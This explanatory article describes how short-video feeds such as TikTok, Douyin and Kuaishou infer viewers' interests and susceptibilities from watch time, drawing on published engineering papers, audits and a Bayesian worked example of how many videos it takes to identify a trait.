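# How short-video feeds learn what each viewer is susceptible to

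## What does a short-video feed observe about a viewer?

A short-video feed is an endless stream of brief clips that an app picks for each viewer and plays one at a time. TikTok popularised the format, and YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels followed. TikTok calls its stream the For You feed and opens it as soon as a viewer starts the app. By TikTok's own count, more than a billion people use the app every month.

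The feed is run by a recommender, a system that selects and orders items for each user. It chooses videos by estimating how likely the viewer is to respond to each one. The accounts a viewer follows influence these choices only a little. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) examined the viewing records of 347 users and found that followed accounts supplied a median of 10% of the recommended videos. To choose the rest, the recommender relies heavily on what the viewer did with earlier videos, which the app's design makes unusually easy to record.

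### One video at a time

A viewer on a bus opens the app, and a clip starts at once, filling the whole screen. It is a dance, and she swipes up after two seconds. She watches the next clip, of a man frying dumplings, to the end, then half of it again when it loops. The third is a joke about landlords. She watches all of it and presses buttons for the first time, to like it and send it to her sister. In about a minute she has produced three records, each tied to a specific video: an early exit, one and a half viewings, and a full viewing with a like and a share.

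In *Seeing Like an Algorithm*, the technology writer Wei (2020) attributes the feed's accuracy mainly to its layout. Because the screen shows one video at a time, everything the viewer does is a response to that video. Replaying it suggests interest, swiping away before the end suggests a lack of it, and tapping on the soundtrack or the creator's profile gives more specific information. The layout also gives an unambiguous measure of watch time, which is how long a viewer stays on a video, including repeats.

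Feeds built on friends' posts give much less clear evidence of what a viewer likes. On Facebook, to use Wei's example, several posts share the screen and scroll past quickly, so the software cannot detect which ones the viewer looked at. If she presses nothing, she may have been bored or mildly pleased, or she may not have noticed the post. Such apps also tend to have a like button but no dislike button, so their operators can see that someone is using the app less but not which posts are putting her off.

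A page of thumbnails, like YouTube's home page, reveals little about what a viewer thinks of the videos they don't click. A click is firm evidence about one video, but the viewer may have looked at only five of the twenty others and rejected only two.

Clicking on a video also requires a small decision. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that swiping removes that decision. He says videos that cater to people's basest impulses do relatively well on TikTok as a result, because people will watch them if they appear but would not choose them from a menu. He infers this from the design and offers no measurements. If he is right, watch time includes responses that a click would have filtered out. Narayanan and Wei also agree that the underlying algorithm is probably a standard recommender that benefits from an interface designed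 to supply it with data.

### The signals TikTok acknowledges

In June 2020, TikTok published an explanation of its recommender that Tech Brew's *TikTok Provides Details on Recommendation System* (2020) described as the first inside look. The explanation is still on the company's website (TikTok, 2023) and groups the inputs into user interactions, information about the video (captions, sounds, hashtags), and device and account settings. TikTok gives the settings less weight because users do not actively express them as preferences. The listed interactions include likes, shares, follows, comments and the viewer's own videos, but not watching. However, TikTok does give finishing a longer video as an example of a strong indicator of interest, and living in the same country as the creator as an example of a weak one.

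Later documents disclose more. TikTok's fuller description lists videos that the viewer "watched, finished, liked, or skipped", and the predictions it describes include the chance that someone will spend a certain amount of time on a video. Netsafe's one-page user guide, *Control your scroll on TikTok*, adds the topics a person has searched for.

Some of these inputs are explicit signals, which viewers give deliberately as feedback, such as a like or a follow. Others are implicit signals, which are behaviour that the system records without the viewer intending to express a preference.

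| What the app can record | Kind of signal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched, finishing, replaying | Implicit | Whether the viewer enjoyed it, or was even looking |
| Skipping | Implicit | Whether the topic, the speaker or the moment was wrong |
| Liking, commenting, sharing, saving as a favourite | Explicit | Whether a comment or share was approving or hostile |
| Following an account | Explicit | Which of the creator's subjects the viewer wanted |
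| Pressing "Not Interested", filtering a keyword | Explicit | How broad the unwanted category is |
| Searching | A deliberate request, though not feedback on a video | Whether curiosity will last beyond the search |
| Language, region, operating system | Neither; a background setting | Nearly everything about personal taste |

Viewers give few explicit signals. Narayanan puts likes at roughly 5% of views on TikTok. The "Not Interested" button is behind a long press or inside the share menu, and *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some users may not know it exists. But the feed can observe watch time for every video it shows.

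TikTok also explains individual recommendations to viewers. In December 2022, it announced the rollout of a panel labelled "Why this video" (TikTok, 2022). The panel gives reasons such as content the person watched, liked or searched for, accounts they follow, or the video's popularity in their region, according to iPhone in Canada's *TikTok Details How it Recommends Videos For You*. These explanations are weak evidence of how the recommender works, because an audit cited in *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) found a significant number of them illogical.

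The list of inputs may also be growing. In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American operation and issued a new privacy policy. Duong and Naidu (2026), in *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*, note that it now covers data from people's interactions with AI. The previous policy said the app did not collect precise GPS location from American users, but Lin points out that the new one permits this in some circumstances. A privacy policy sets out what a company may collect, but it doesn't show that the recommender uses that data. Silver Lake, an investment firm with a stake in the venture, has published its plan to retrain the recommender on American data, so earlier findings may not carry over exactly.

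### Checking from outside

Researchers have no access to the recommender, so they mostly study it in one of two ways.

A test account, also called a sock puppet or bot, is an account that researchers or a program operate by a fixed rule, such as "watch every cooking video to the end and skip everything else". Researchers usually also run a baseline account, which shows no particular interest and may skip everything. If the test account's feed fills with recipes and the baseline's does not, the rule is the likely cause.

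Kaplan and colleagues used such accounts to show that a log of what was watched and skipped was enough to reproduce one account's personalisation. They intercepted the traffic that the mobile app sends to TikTok's servers and found that the app reports watching behaviour through several channels. They then copied the history of an account that had watched cooking videos and sent it to the servers as if it came from four new accounts, none of which had played the videos. In the next 200 recommendations for each account, the four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, with no statistically detectable difference, and considerably more than three baseline accounts. The experiment did not measure how much other signals, such as location, friends and search history, add for a real person.

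In a data donation study, real users give researchers a copy of the data that a platform holds on them. European data protection law entitles users to this copy, and TikTok lets them download it. According to *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), the viewing history in the file contains a link to each video and the time at which viewing began, but not how long it lasted. Researchers therefore use the gap between one start time and the next as the viewing time. If one video began at 12:12:12 and the next at 12:12:24, the viewer stayed on the first for twelve seconds.

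The gap method, which infers viewing time from the time between videos, cannot tell whether a viewer spent twelve seconds watching or had put her phone down. Research groups handle this differently. Masood and colleagues, who gathered histories from 100 people, discarded any view longer than three times the video's length for part of their analysis. Revealing Reality's *Infinite Scroll*, a British report on teenagers, removed only gaps of more than an hour. TikTok has better data than its users can donate because the app reports viewing behaviour as it happens.

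### How many observations an hour yields

The Washington Post and a group of researchers followed 800 American TikTok users for five months. According to Gallagher (2025), in *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, light users began by swiping every 15.1 seconds and ended at 12.9, while heavy users went from 11.4 to 10.1. At ten seconds per video, an hour holds

3,600 ÷ 10 = 360 videos,

and so 360 measurements of watch time. At Narayanan's 5%, the same hour would bring about 18 likes. Someone who spends the hour choosing ten-minute videos from a page of thumbnails makes six choices.

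The heavy users in the Post's sample spent around four hours a day on the app, which works out to about 1,400 videos. People in other samples watched fewer. The donors in Masood and colleagues' study averaged 332 videos a day, and seven British children aged 14 to 16 in Revealing Reality's report averaged 708. Pace also depends on the setting. When Masood and colleagues had people browse TikTok on a computer for ten minutes, the group averages ranged from 22 to 31 videos, or roughly 130 to 190 an hour.

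The ten-second average combines many very short views with fewer, longer ones. In the seven children's histories, around half or more of the videos were on screen for five seconds or less. One 16-year-old, Poppy, saw 31,656 videos in January 2026 and left 62% of them within five seconds. Such a viewer mostly rejects what the feed shows, so the occasional long view stands out.

### The first swipes, and the guesses after them

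When a person opens a new account, the recommender has to choose videos without any record of them. Engineers call this the cold start problem. To address it, TikTok invites new users to pick categories such as pets or travel. Those who decline get a general selection of popular videos, and their first likes, comments and replays help choose the next ones.

From then on, every slot in the feed involves a trade-off. The recommender can show a video much like those that have already held the viewer's attention, which is called exploitation, or try a less certain choice to learn more about her, which is called exploration. A feed that only exploits would keep showing the woman on the bus dumpling videos and never gather evidence that she also likes chess. Exploration uses some slots on videos she doesn't want, but she can skip each one with a flick of the thumb, so a bad guess does little harm.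 Narayanan thinks this is why TikTok can explore more than its rivals do. TikTok says the unexpected videos give viewers variety and help the system gauge what is popular with wider audiences.

Exploration can also reveal a taste the viewer has never expressed and may not have noticed in herself. The feed can learn this from her response to the chess video because she did not ask for it.

### Interest, susceptibility and vulnerability

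Suppose three people each watch 40 seconds of the same 45-second video, in which a woman describes the week after a breakup. The first writes songs and collects such stories, and would say, if asked, that she wants more of them. The second finds it very hard to swipe away from a person crying on camera. He considers it a silly way to spend an evening, though he loses nothing but the time. The third separated from her partner a month ago, and every video like this leaves her more miserable and keeps her awake.

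The songwriter has an interest, meaning that she likes some content and would endorse that liking on reflection. The man has a susceptibility, meaning that he responds unusually strongly to a kind of content, whether or not he approves of his response. Many susceptibilities are harmless, but the recently separated woman has a vulnerability, which is a susceptibility to content that harms the person.

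All three have the same recorded watch time, 40 seconds out of 45. Other behaviour might distinguish them. The songwriter may save the clip, and the woman who cannot sleep may be watching at three in the morning. But TikTok's listed predictions cover acts such as liking, finishing, skipping, following and staying for a certain time, and do not include whether a video did the viewer any good.

In July 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported, from a test with more than 100 automated accounts, that watch time was the signal that mattered most. *How TikTok's Algorithm Figures You Out* says in summary that TikTok needed only this signal to work out what someone wanted to watch. 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal* quotes Guillaume Chaslot, founder of the monitoring group AlgoTransparency, who warned that the algorithm could "learn your vulnerabilities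 much faster".

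## How does the system turn seconds of watching into a guess about one person?

The woman on the bus watched one and a half loops of a video of a man frying dumplings. The recommender uses that record and others like it to estimate whether she would finish, skip or like videos she has not seen, and how long she would watch them. Those estimates are enough to choose her next clip, so the recommender can fill her feed with cooking without storing any statement that she is hungry, bored or fond of food.

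Most of the public detail about how these systems work comes from papers by engineers at two Chinese companies, ByteDance and Kuaishou. ByteDance created TikTok and runs Douyin, its Chinese counterpart. Kuaishou runs a competing app with about 400 million daily users. The papers describe broadly the same sequence of steps.

### From one swipe to the next video

When the viewer swipes, the app logs the view. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) lists the contents of such a record: the video, its creator and tags, the time of viewing, the seconds played, the video's length, and any action such as a like, a comment or a visit to the creator's profile.

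The next step is retrieval, in which fast, rough methods narrow the catalogue to a much smaller set of candidates, such as videos that resemble ones she finished. No model can examine the whole catalogue for her, because Kuaishou has billions of videos and handles more than 400,000 requests a second, each of which it must answer within half a second.

A more detailed model then ranks the candidates, often after a lighter model has narrowed them down. It predicts several behaviours separately for each video. In *Make It Long, Keep It Fast*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three of these predictions on Douyin data: finishing the video, skipping it quickly, and clicking through to the creator's page. The system then combines the predictions for each video into one score.

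The last step, re-ranking, adjusts the selection as a whole. If the ten highest-scoring videos all show dumplings, the system may put other topics between them. Operators can also apply safety rules at this point to remove or demote videos that earlier steps let through. According to *DIRECTOR* (2026), several programs propose selections for Kuaishou's main feed and another evaluates them, and 99% of requests clear this stage in under 30 milliseconds. A video then plays, and the system adds her response to the log.

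### Viewers and videos as lists of numbers

Retrieval compares a person with a video using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent viewers and videos. Similar viewers and videos have embeddings that lie close together.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. The woman on the bus is (0.9, 0.1), the dumpling video is (0.8, 0.2) and the dance is (0.1, 0.9). To measure how well she matches a video, the system multiplies the numbers pair by pair and adds the results:

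dumplings: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

dance: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The dumplings are the better match. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each one means. The numbers start out arbitrary, and after each recorded view the training program adjusts them slightly to bring its prediction closer to what the viewer did. Videos that keep the same people watching therefore end up with similar numbers, even if their captions have nothing in common. This lets a recommender pick up a pattern of response that no one has named.

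A single embedding, or list of numbers, can misrepresent a viewer who likes both cooking and chess, because a point halfway between the two may be close to neither. *RecGPT* (2024) reports a test on Kuaishou in which the system produced six embeddings for each viewer and searched for videos near any of them.

A new video is harder to classify because nobody has watched it yet, so Kuaishou's engineers also use its content. They feed a model the caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames, and turn the result into a short series of codes that run from broad to specific. In *Beyond Item IDs* (2026), Sun, Lin and colleagues at Google describe a similar method for an unnamed short-video platform with billions of users. In their example, the codes separate sandbox games from shooting games. When the engineers replaced the usual video identifiers in viewers' histories with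 such codes, satisfied views of recently uploaded videos rose by 6.81%. The feed can thus use a viewer's history with a topic to recommend a clip that hardly anyone has seen.

### The scoring formula of 2021

TikTok's own method for merging predictions into a score became partly public in December 2021, when Ben Smith of The New York Times reported on an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101". Engineers in Beijing had written it for nontechnical colleagues, and an employee who was disturbed by the spread of content that could encourage self-harm passed it to the newspaper. The Times did not publish the document itself. A TikTok spokesperson confirmed that it was authentic, according to Gizmodo. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reproduces the formula, which the document gave in simplified form:

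score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the terms, so the usual reading is an inference. On that reading, each P is the predicted probability that the viewer will take a given action on the video, E(playtime) is the time she is expected to spend watching it, and each V is the value the company places on the corresponding behaviour. P(play) is the least clear term because every clip in the feed starts automatically. It may count only plays that last beyond some minimum.

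The example below uses invented numbers. The company values a like at 10, a comment at 20, a second of viewing at 1 and a play at 2.

| Term | Another dumpling video | Another landlord joke |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 | 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 |
| Comment | 0.005 × 20 = 0.1 | 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 |
| Playtime | 25 × 1 = 25 | 14 × 1 = 14 |
| Play | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| **Score** | **27.1** | **17.6** |

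The dumplings win because she would probably watch them for longer. If the company valued a second at 0.1 instead of 1, the joke would win by 5.0 to 4.6. The woman and the predictions are the same in both cases, so the values the company assigns determine which of her tendencies the feed serves.

According to the document, TikTok's main goal was to increase daily active users, which it pursued through time spent in the app and repeat visits. The document also described how the recommender might adjust a video's score, raising it if the viewer had watched the creator before and lowering it if she had already seen that category that day, to avoid boredom, or if the video asked outright for likes. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, told the Times that "most of what I've seen seems pretty normal".

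The formula is five years old and out of date. It was a simplification even when it was new, and the public never learned its weights. Kuaishou's engineers have moved away from such fixed weights in OneRec, the newer system their report describes. They found that hand-tuned weights were inaccurate and did not vary between viewers, so they trained a neural network to combine the predictions differently for each viewer.

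### Why seconds need correcting

Playtime supplies most of the evidence, but raw playtime is misleading. Suppose the woman watches all of a 12-second dumpling clip, then 20 seconds of a three-minute lecture on tenants' rights. She spent more time on the lecture, though the dumpling clip held her attention better. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out that longer videos can be watched for longer. A model that learns from uncorrected seconds may therefore favour long videos. Using the percentage watched may instead favour short ones, because almost anyone will finish a six-second clip.

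Watch times also come in clumps. Quick skips are near zero, full views are at about the video's length, and replays are longer. If half the viewers leave a video after one second and the other half after 41, the average watch time is 21 seconds, even though nobody left at that point.

*Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) describes two of several corrections engineers have tried. D2Q groups videos by length and fits a separate model to each group. Someone who finished a ten-second video might have watched forty seconds if there had been more, so the second method, CWM, estimates how long she would have stayed. But CWM ignores replays, which are among the strongest signs that a video held someone's attention.

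Kuaishou's more recent method compares each view with the same person's past. As the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) explains, it groups the viewer's earlier videos by length, using wider groups for longer videos, and calculates

q = earlier videos in the group that she played no longer than this one ÷ all her earlier videos in the group.

If she has seen 200 videos of about this length and played 188 of them for no longer than the current one, q is 188 ÷ 200 = 0.94. In each batch of training data, the quarter of views with the highest q count as successes. Views where the viewer pressed "dislike" count as failures, and the rest have no effect. A quick skip alone therefore doesn't count against a video in this part of the training. Other systems treat skips more severely. The one in *RECAP* (2026) records a negative response whenever someone leaves within seven seconds without finishing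 the video.

Because the system compares each view with the viewer's own past, finishing one more clip reveals little about someone who finishes nearly everything, while a habitual skipper who stays for 40 seconds gets a very high q. After this correction, watch time comes close to measuring what a viewer is susceptible to, whether or not they endorse it. Removing the effect of length does not change the purpose, however. Kuaishou's engineers chose playtime as the reward partly because it tracks the total time people spend in the app.

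### Two reasons a feed can change quickly

People often say that the algorithm "learns" within minutes, which can describe either of two processes.

A recommender's model is a very long calculation. Training on past behaviour sets some of its numbers, called weights. The system supplies the others, called inputs, for each request. Engineers can change the weights by retraining the model on new data. The system can also change the result without changing the weights, by feeding in the viewer's latest actions as input. In the same way, a tax calculator gives a different answer when someone enters a new salary, even though the tax rules are the same.

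Suppose that among millions of earlier viewers, those who left a dance clip and replayed a cooking clip tended to finish videos about sharpening knives. Training has already encoded this pattern in the model's weights. When the woman on the bus does the same two things, they enter the model as input, and at the next request it predicts a higher chance that she will watch the knife video to the end. A few of her actions are enough to change the prediction because the model was trained on other viewers' behavior, though how many it takes to make the prediction reliable is a statistical question.

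Published systems have separate components for a viewer's most recent actions. OneRec takes in the last 20 interactions, including the seconds played and the length of each video. Sun and colleagues use one component to process the latest actions in real time and another to process the long history. Meituan, a Chinese shopping and delivery app, does the same outside video. According to *SessionRec* (2025), each time a user makes a request, Meituan's recommender combines a stored history that ends the day before with a live stream of the current day's actions.

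Retraining can add information that fresh input cannot, such as a song that became popular this morning, a new joke format, or a change in what tends to hold viewers who like cooking. It can also be personal if the system keeps an embedding for the woman under her account number, because that embedding is a weight that retraining can adjust.

This makes it hard for outsiders to tell the two processes apart. The cooking history that Kaplan and colleagues copied to new accounts could have worked as input, by updating embeddings, or in both ways.

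### How Monolith keeps its weights fresh

ByteDance's *Monolith* paper (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail a recommendation system that continues training, with rapid updates, while people use it.

Their work starts with the table that holds the embeddings, which has a row for each identifier, including every viewer and every video, and grows as more arrive. To save memory, many companies let several identifiers share a row. The woman on the bus might then share hers with a retired angler, and what he watched would change the numbers that represent her.

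Monolith uses cuckoo hashing to give each identifier its own row. Every identifier has one possible place in each of two tables. If a new identifier's place is taken, the identifier already there moves to its place in the other table. That move may displace another identifier, and the process repeats until every identifier has a place.

To measure the benefit of keeping identifiers separate, Liu and colleagues trained a model on 25 million film ratings from about 162,000 people. In one version, they forced 7.73% of user identifiers and 2.86% of film identifiers to share entries in the model's table. The version without sharing predicted ratings better from its first pass through the data. A ByteDance model in live use also performed better without sharing.

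Monolith doesn't create embeddings for identifiers that have appeared only a few times, because there is too little data to train them well, and it deletes the embeddings of identifiers that have been inactive for a set period. A person who has just installed an app may therefore have no embedding, and the system would then depend on her recent actions as input.

#### Training on a stream

The system receives separate records of what it showed a viewer and what she did, sometimes out of order. A program matches them using a key unique to each request and produces a training example, such as "this viewer, this video, a like". Ordinary batch training collects these examples in storage before the model learns from them, while Monolith's online training sends them to the training machines as they arrive.

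The machines that train the model are separate from those that answer viewers' requests, so the new weights have to travel from one to the other. The full model takes up several terabytes, far too much to copy every minute. But only a small share of the rows changes in any minute, and Monolith sends only those. In the paper's example, 100,000 rows change, each with 1,024 numbers of four bytes:

100,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 400 megabytes a minute.

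The neural network's weights, which all viewers share, change much more slowly. Monolith sends them once a day, when traffic is low, so a viewer's embedding can be a minute old while the weights used to interpret it date from the night before.

#### What the fresher weights gained

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with a standard statistic called AUC. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen item that got the response, such as a click, than to one that did not. Random guessing would score 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

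Researchers used a public advertising dataset to simulate updating a model at different intervals. They trained the model on five days of clicks, then tested it on the next two days, with or without updates during that time.

| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating the weights more often helped each time, but the added benefit shrank quickly. Shortening the interval from five hours to one hour added 0.12 points, and shortening it to half an hour added another 0.02. The gain was far larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues do not state how old the comparison model's weights were, so the live result cannot show how much of the benefit came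 from updating every minute instead of, say, every few hours.

Both tests involved advertisements. The paper names only one product that uses Monolith, BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance offers to other businesses. Monolith shows what ByteDance could do in 2022, and TikTok probably used something similar, but the paper does not establish that TikTok's feed ran on Monolith.

### Histories of ten thousand videos

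Since then, much of the published progress has been in the input, especially in how much of a viewer's history the model can use at once. To score a new cooking video, older systems searched that history for the hundred or so most relevant items and passed only those to the ranking model. *LONGER* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance model that can process 10,000 past actions directly. At the average pace of the British teenagers in Revealing Reality's study, that would be two weeks of viewing.

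The models use attention, a calculation that gives more weight to the more relevant parts of the input. Suppose a model is scoring a cooking video and assigns relevance values of 3, 1 and 0 to three past views. It raises the constant e (about 2.72) to each of these powers, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by the total. The three views then receive 84%, 11% and 4% of the weight. The same views would get different weights if the model were scoring a different video. A night of breakup videos can therefore have almost no effect on the score of a recipe video but a large effect on the score of another breakup video.

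In the usual form of attention, the model also compares every past view with every other, so doubling the history roughly quadruples that part of the work. Guan and colleagues kept only the comparisons between the candidate and each past view. With 10,000 views, their model needed about 21 billion arithmetic operations per prediction, compared with 236 billion for the usual design. They also reduced the computation needed for training by using histories that averaged 2,000 views, then used the trained model on histories of up to 10,000.

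Recent behaviour remains especially useful. Chai and colleagues built their model's summary of a user's history around 100 selected actions. The model predicted better when these were the latest 100 than when they were spread evenly over the whole history.

Meta has designed long-history models too, including one called HSTU. In their offline comparison, Guan and colleagues found that HSTU gave a 0.31% improvement in predicting whether a viewer would finish a video, compared with 0.49% for their own design. They had shrunk HSTU to roughly match their design's computing needs, so the result does not show how Meta's full-size version performs.

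ByteDance has since looked for ways to share the computation needed to process all this history. *SepLRM* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a large model that encodes a person's behaviour once and stores the result for many smaller models to use. The same encoded history can serve different stages of a recommender and different parts of the business, including advertising and shopping.

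### Generating the next video

Kuaishou has tried to replace the steps of the pipeline with a single model, OneRec, which produces recommendations much as a language model produces text. Each video has three content codes, each with 8,192 possible values. The model uses the viewer's history to predict the first code of a video she might want, then the second given the first, and then the third. The system then looks up which video the codes belong to. In live use, OneRec generates 512 candidates, and another model scores them and selects the best. OneRec can also use a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos, which would take the British teenagers about 20 weeks to accumulate.

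On its own, the generating model only matched Kuaishou's existing pipeline. It did better once the engineers added the scoring model to choose among the candidates. The results therefore depend heavily on what the scoring model rewards, and the team calls its reward design "very rudimentary". In one experiment, the engineers rewarded OneRec only for the predicted chance of a view. Watch time was 5.2% higher than with the old pipeline, but people viewed 15% fewer videos. Most of that drop was there before the reward training. The engineers also found that without filters, OneRec showed many more videos from "viral content farms", accounts that mostly recycle other people's clips. Lowering the reward for such videos cut their exposure by 9.59% without reducing time in the app.

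The older steps are still in use. In mid-2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of Kuaishou's requests. By February 2026, OneRec's successor, OneRec-V2, was the production system in two of Kuaishou's main settings, according to *PIT* (2026). *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that generated candidates made up 57% of the videos shown in Kwai, the company's app in Brazil, but still passed through ranking and re-ranking. That version of OneRec has separate components for watch time, sharing and cold start, each with its own quota of candidates.

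*RECAP* describes a different use of language models. A model reads the captions of up to 500 videos that a person watched effectively, 50 at a time, and revises a written profile of her as it goes. She could read this profile, unlike an embedding, and recognise herself in it or object to it.

Companies judge these changes with online A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one.

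| Source | Setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues | Douyin, short-video advertisements | Histories of up to 10,000 actions | Advertiser value up 2.15% |
| Guan and colleagues | Douyin, one month | Histories of up to 10,000 videos | Time in app up 0.93%, finished videos up 3.35% |
| Sun and colleagues | Unnamed short-video platform | 2,000 past videos instead of 800, with content codes and a larger model | Satisfied watch time up 1.42% |
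| Chen and colleagues | ByteDance advertising | One encoded history for many models | Advertiser value up 2.11% |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | Kuaishou, one week | Generated candidates plus a scoring model | Time in app up 0.54% |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Kuaishou | Second version against the first | Time in app up 0.47% |
| *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | Kwai Brazil, one week | Separate components for separate goals | Time per device up 0.37% |

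For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, OneRec's 0.54% gain is about 19 seconds a day. Kuaishou considers even 0.1% statistically significant, and with hundreds of millions of users such gains are valuable. But each test compares a new recommender with one that was already highly personalised, so the results do not measure how much time personalisation as a whole adds. The results also come from the companies that built the systems.

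Guan and colleagues found the largest gains among people who used Douyin least, whose time in the app rose 2.0%, compared with 1.1% for heavy users. The engineers attribute this to better personalisation where recent behaviour is sparse, which suggests that a long memory helps the system most with people who have provided little recent data. The average user also saw 1.6% more content categories.

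### What TikTok runs today

These papers show what is technically feasible and what the services most closely related to TikTok use, but they leave TikTok's own feed largely undocumented. Guan and colleagues mention both TikTok and Douyin as examples of the problem they are solving, but their live results come from Douyin. Chai and colleagues write that LONGER runs in dozens of settings at ByteDance, but the tests they report are from Douyin's advertising and shopping services.

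Outsiders therefore do not know how TikTok now weighs a second of viewing against a like, or whether it still uses fixed values. They also do not know how much viewing history it reads, how it corrects for video length, when it updates its weights, or what rules it applies when it re-ranks videos for variety and safety.

The new owners of the American version plan to retrain the recommender on American data, but it is unclear whether they will keep ByteDance's model design, goals or pace of updates. Retraining would change the model's weights, and therefore what it predicts from a given history, but it need not change how quickly the feed responds. As long as the model takes recent actions as input, the woman's replay of the dumpling video can still influence what she sees later on the same bus ride.

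## How many videos does it take, in principle, to identify a trait?

A recommender can change its next prediction as soon as a viewer lingers on one sad video. But she may have lingered because she responds strongly to sad videos in general, or because she looked out of the bus window for ten seconds, and it takes repeated observations to tell which. One way to estimate how many is to treat each sad video as a small statistical test of the viewer and add up the results.

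### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 2% of viewers respond strongly to sad videos. They linger on 60% of the sad videos they see, while everyone else lingers on 15%. A new viewer has no history, so the probability that she is a strong responder starts at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each observation multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The factor is the chance of seeing that behaviour from a strong responder, divided by the chance of seeing it from anyone else:

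lingering: 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4

skipping: 0.40 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.47

If she lingers on the first sad video, the odds become 4 to 49, a probability of 7.5%. A second linger raises it to 25%, a third to 57% and a fifth to 95%. But such a run is unusual, because even a strong responder skips four sad videos in ten. Each skip undoes about half the effect of a linger.

To find the average pace, it helps to take the natural logarithm of each factor. The result is an amount of evidence in units called nats, which can be added together. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A linger is worth 1.39 nats and a skip −0.75, so a strong responder yields on average

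0.60 × 1.39 − 0.40 × 0.75 ≈ 0.53 nats per sad video.

A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Getting there from 1 to 49 means multiplying the odds by 441, which takes 6.09 nats:

6.09 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 11.5 sad videos.

On average, 11 or 12 sad videos are enough to identify the trait, but the result depends heavily on chance. After 12 videos, a viewer who lingered on seven has an 89% probability of having the trait. That probability would be 48% with six lingers and 98% with eight.

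### Most of the time goes on waiting

At ten seconds each, 12 videos last two minutes. But a feed that has not yet adapted to the viewer shows few sad videos. Two realistic shares come from Kaplan and colleagues, whose baseline accounts received 8.5% cooking videos and 1.5% sports betting videos. If sad videos were as common as cooking videos, the viewer would have to go through about 135 videos to see enough of them, which takes 23 minutes. If they were as rare as sports betting videos, she would need about 770 videos, or more than two hours.

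The main bottleneck is therefore how seldom the viewer sees a video on the topic. Making the trait rarer adds little to the wait. If only one viewer in 1,000 were a strong responder, instead of one in 50, the test would need about 17 sad videos instead of 11 or 12. A rare topic adds far more, because many other videos come between one observation and the next. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that the feed amplifies some topics less than others because users seldom come across them. Amplification usually began within 200 videos for its test accounts, but the study used common topics, and the accounts also liked videos and followed creators.

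One way a recommender can shorten the wait is to learn from related topics. Suppose a fifth of the feed consists of people talking quietly to the camera, and strong responders linger on 30% of these videos while others linger on 20%. Each one yields only 0.03 nats, about a nineteenth of what a sad video yields, but they are common enough that, with sad videos at 1.5% of the feed, the number of videos needed falls from 770 to about 450.

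The recommender can also show more of the topic as the probability rises. If sad videos start at 1.5% of the feed, showing the first three takes 200 videos. If the recommender then raises the share to 20%, the remaining eight or nine take only about 40 more. This is a much larger reduction, and only a system that chooses which videos to show can achieve it.

Finally, other viewers' histories can supply a better starting guess. If 10% of people who skip dances and watch late at night are strong responders, the estimate for a newcomer who does both starts at 10% instead of 2%. The feed then needs to show her about eight sad videos to identify the trait.

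### Measurements of the cold start

Researchers have measured how quickly real recommenders get past the cold start, though mostly outside short video. In *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm*, Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov (2025) trained several models on records of films, beers, artworks and beauty products. They gave each model a few randomly chosen items from a person's history and checked how well it predicted that person's next choice. Accuracy levelled off after about 4 to 12 items, depending on the model and the dataset. The models did not change during this test, so the improvement came entirely from giving them more items.

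That is close to the 11 or 12 sad videos in the example, but the two numbers measure different things. Rating a beer is more deliberate than failing to swipe, so each rating probably carries more information. A model can also predict the average person's next choice well without having detected anything unusual about that person. *Intent-Driven Semantic ID Generation for Grounded Conversational News Recommendation* (2026) describes a news recommender with a similar cut-off. It treats fewer than ten interactions as too sparse to show stable preferences reliably, so it adds profile information for those users.

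Some services question new users directly. *Breaking the Cold-Start Barrier* (2025) describes methods that pick the most informative items and ask a new user to react to them, which builds a profile faster than waiting for ordinary use. But the questions interrupt people, and not everyone answers. A short-video feed can get the same kind of information by playing a video and recording whether the viewer stays or swipes.

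### Choosing what to test

Mathematicians study the trade-off between exploration and exploitation as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandits", a nickname for slot machines. A gambler has to choose among several machines with unknown payout rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In a feed, the machines are topics or videos, and a payout occurs when the viewer lingers.

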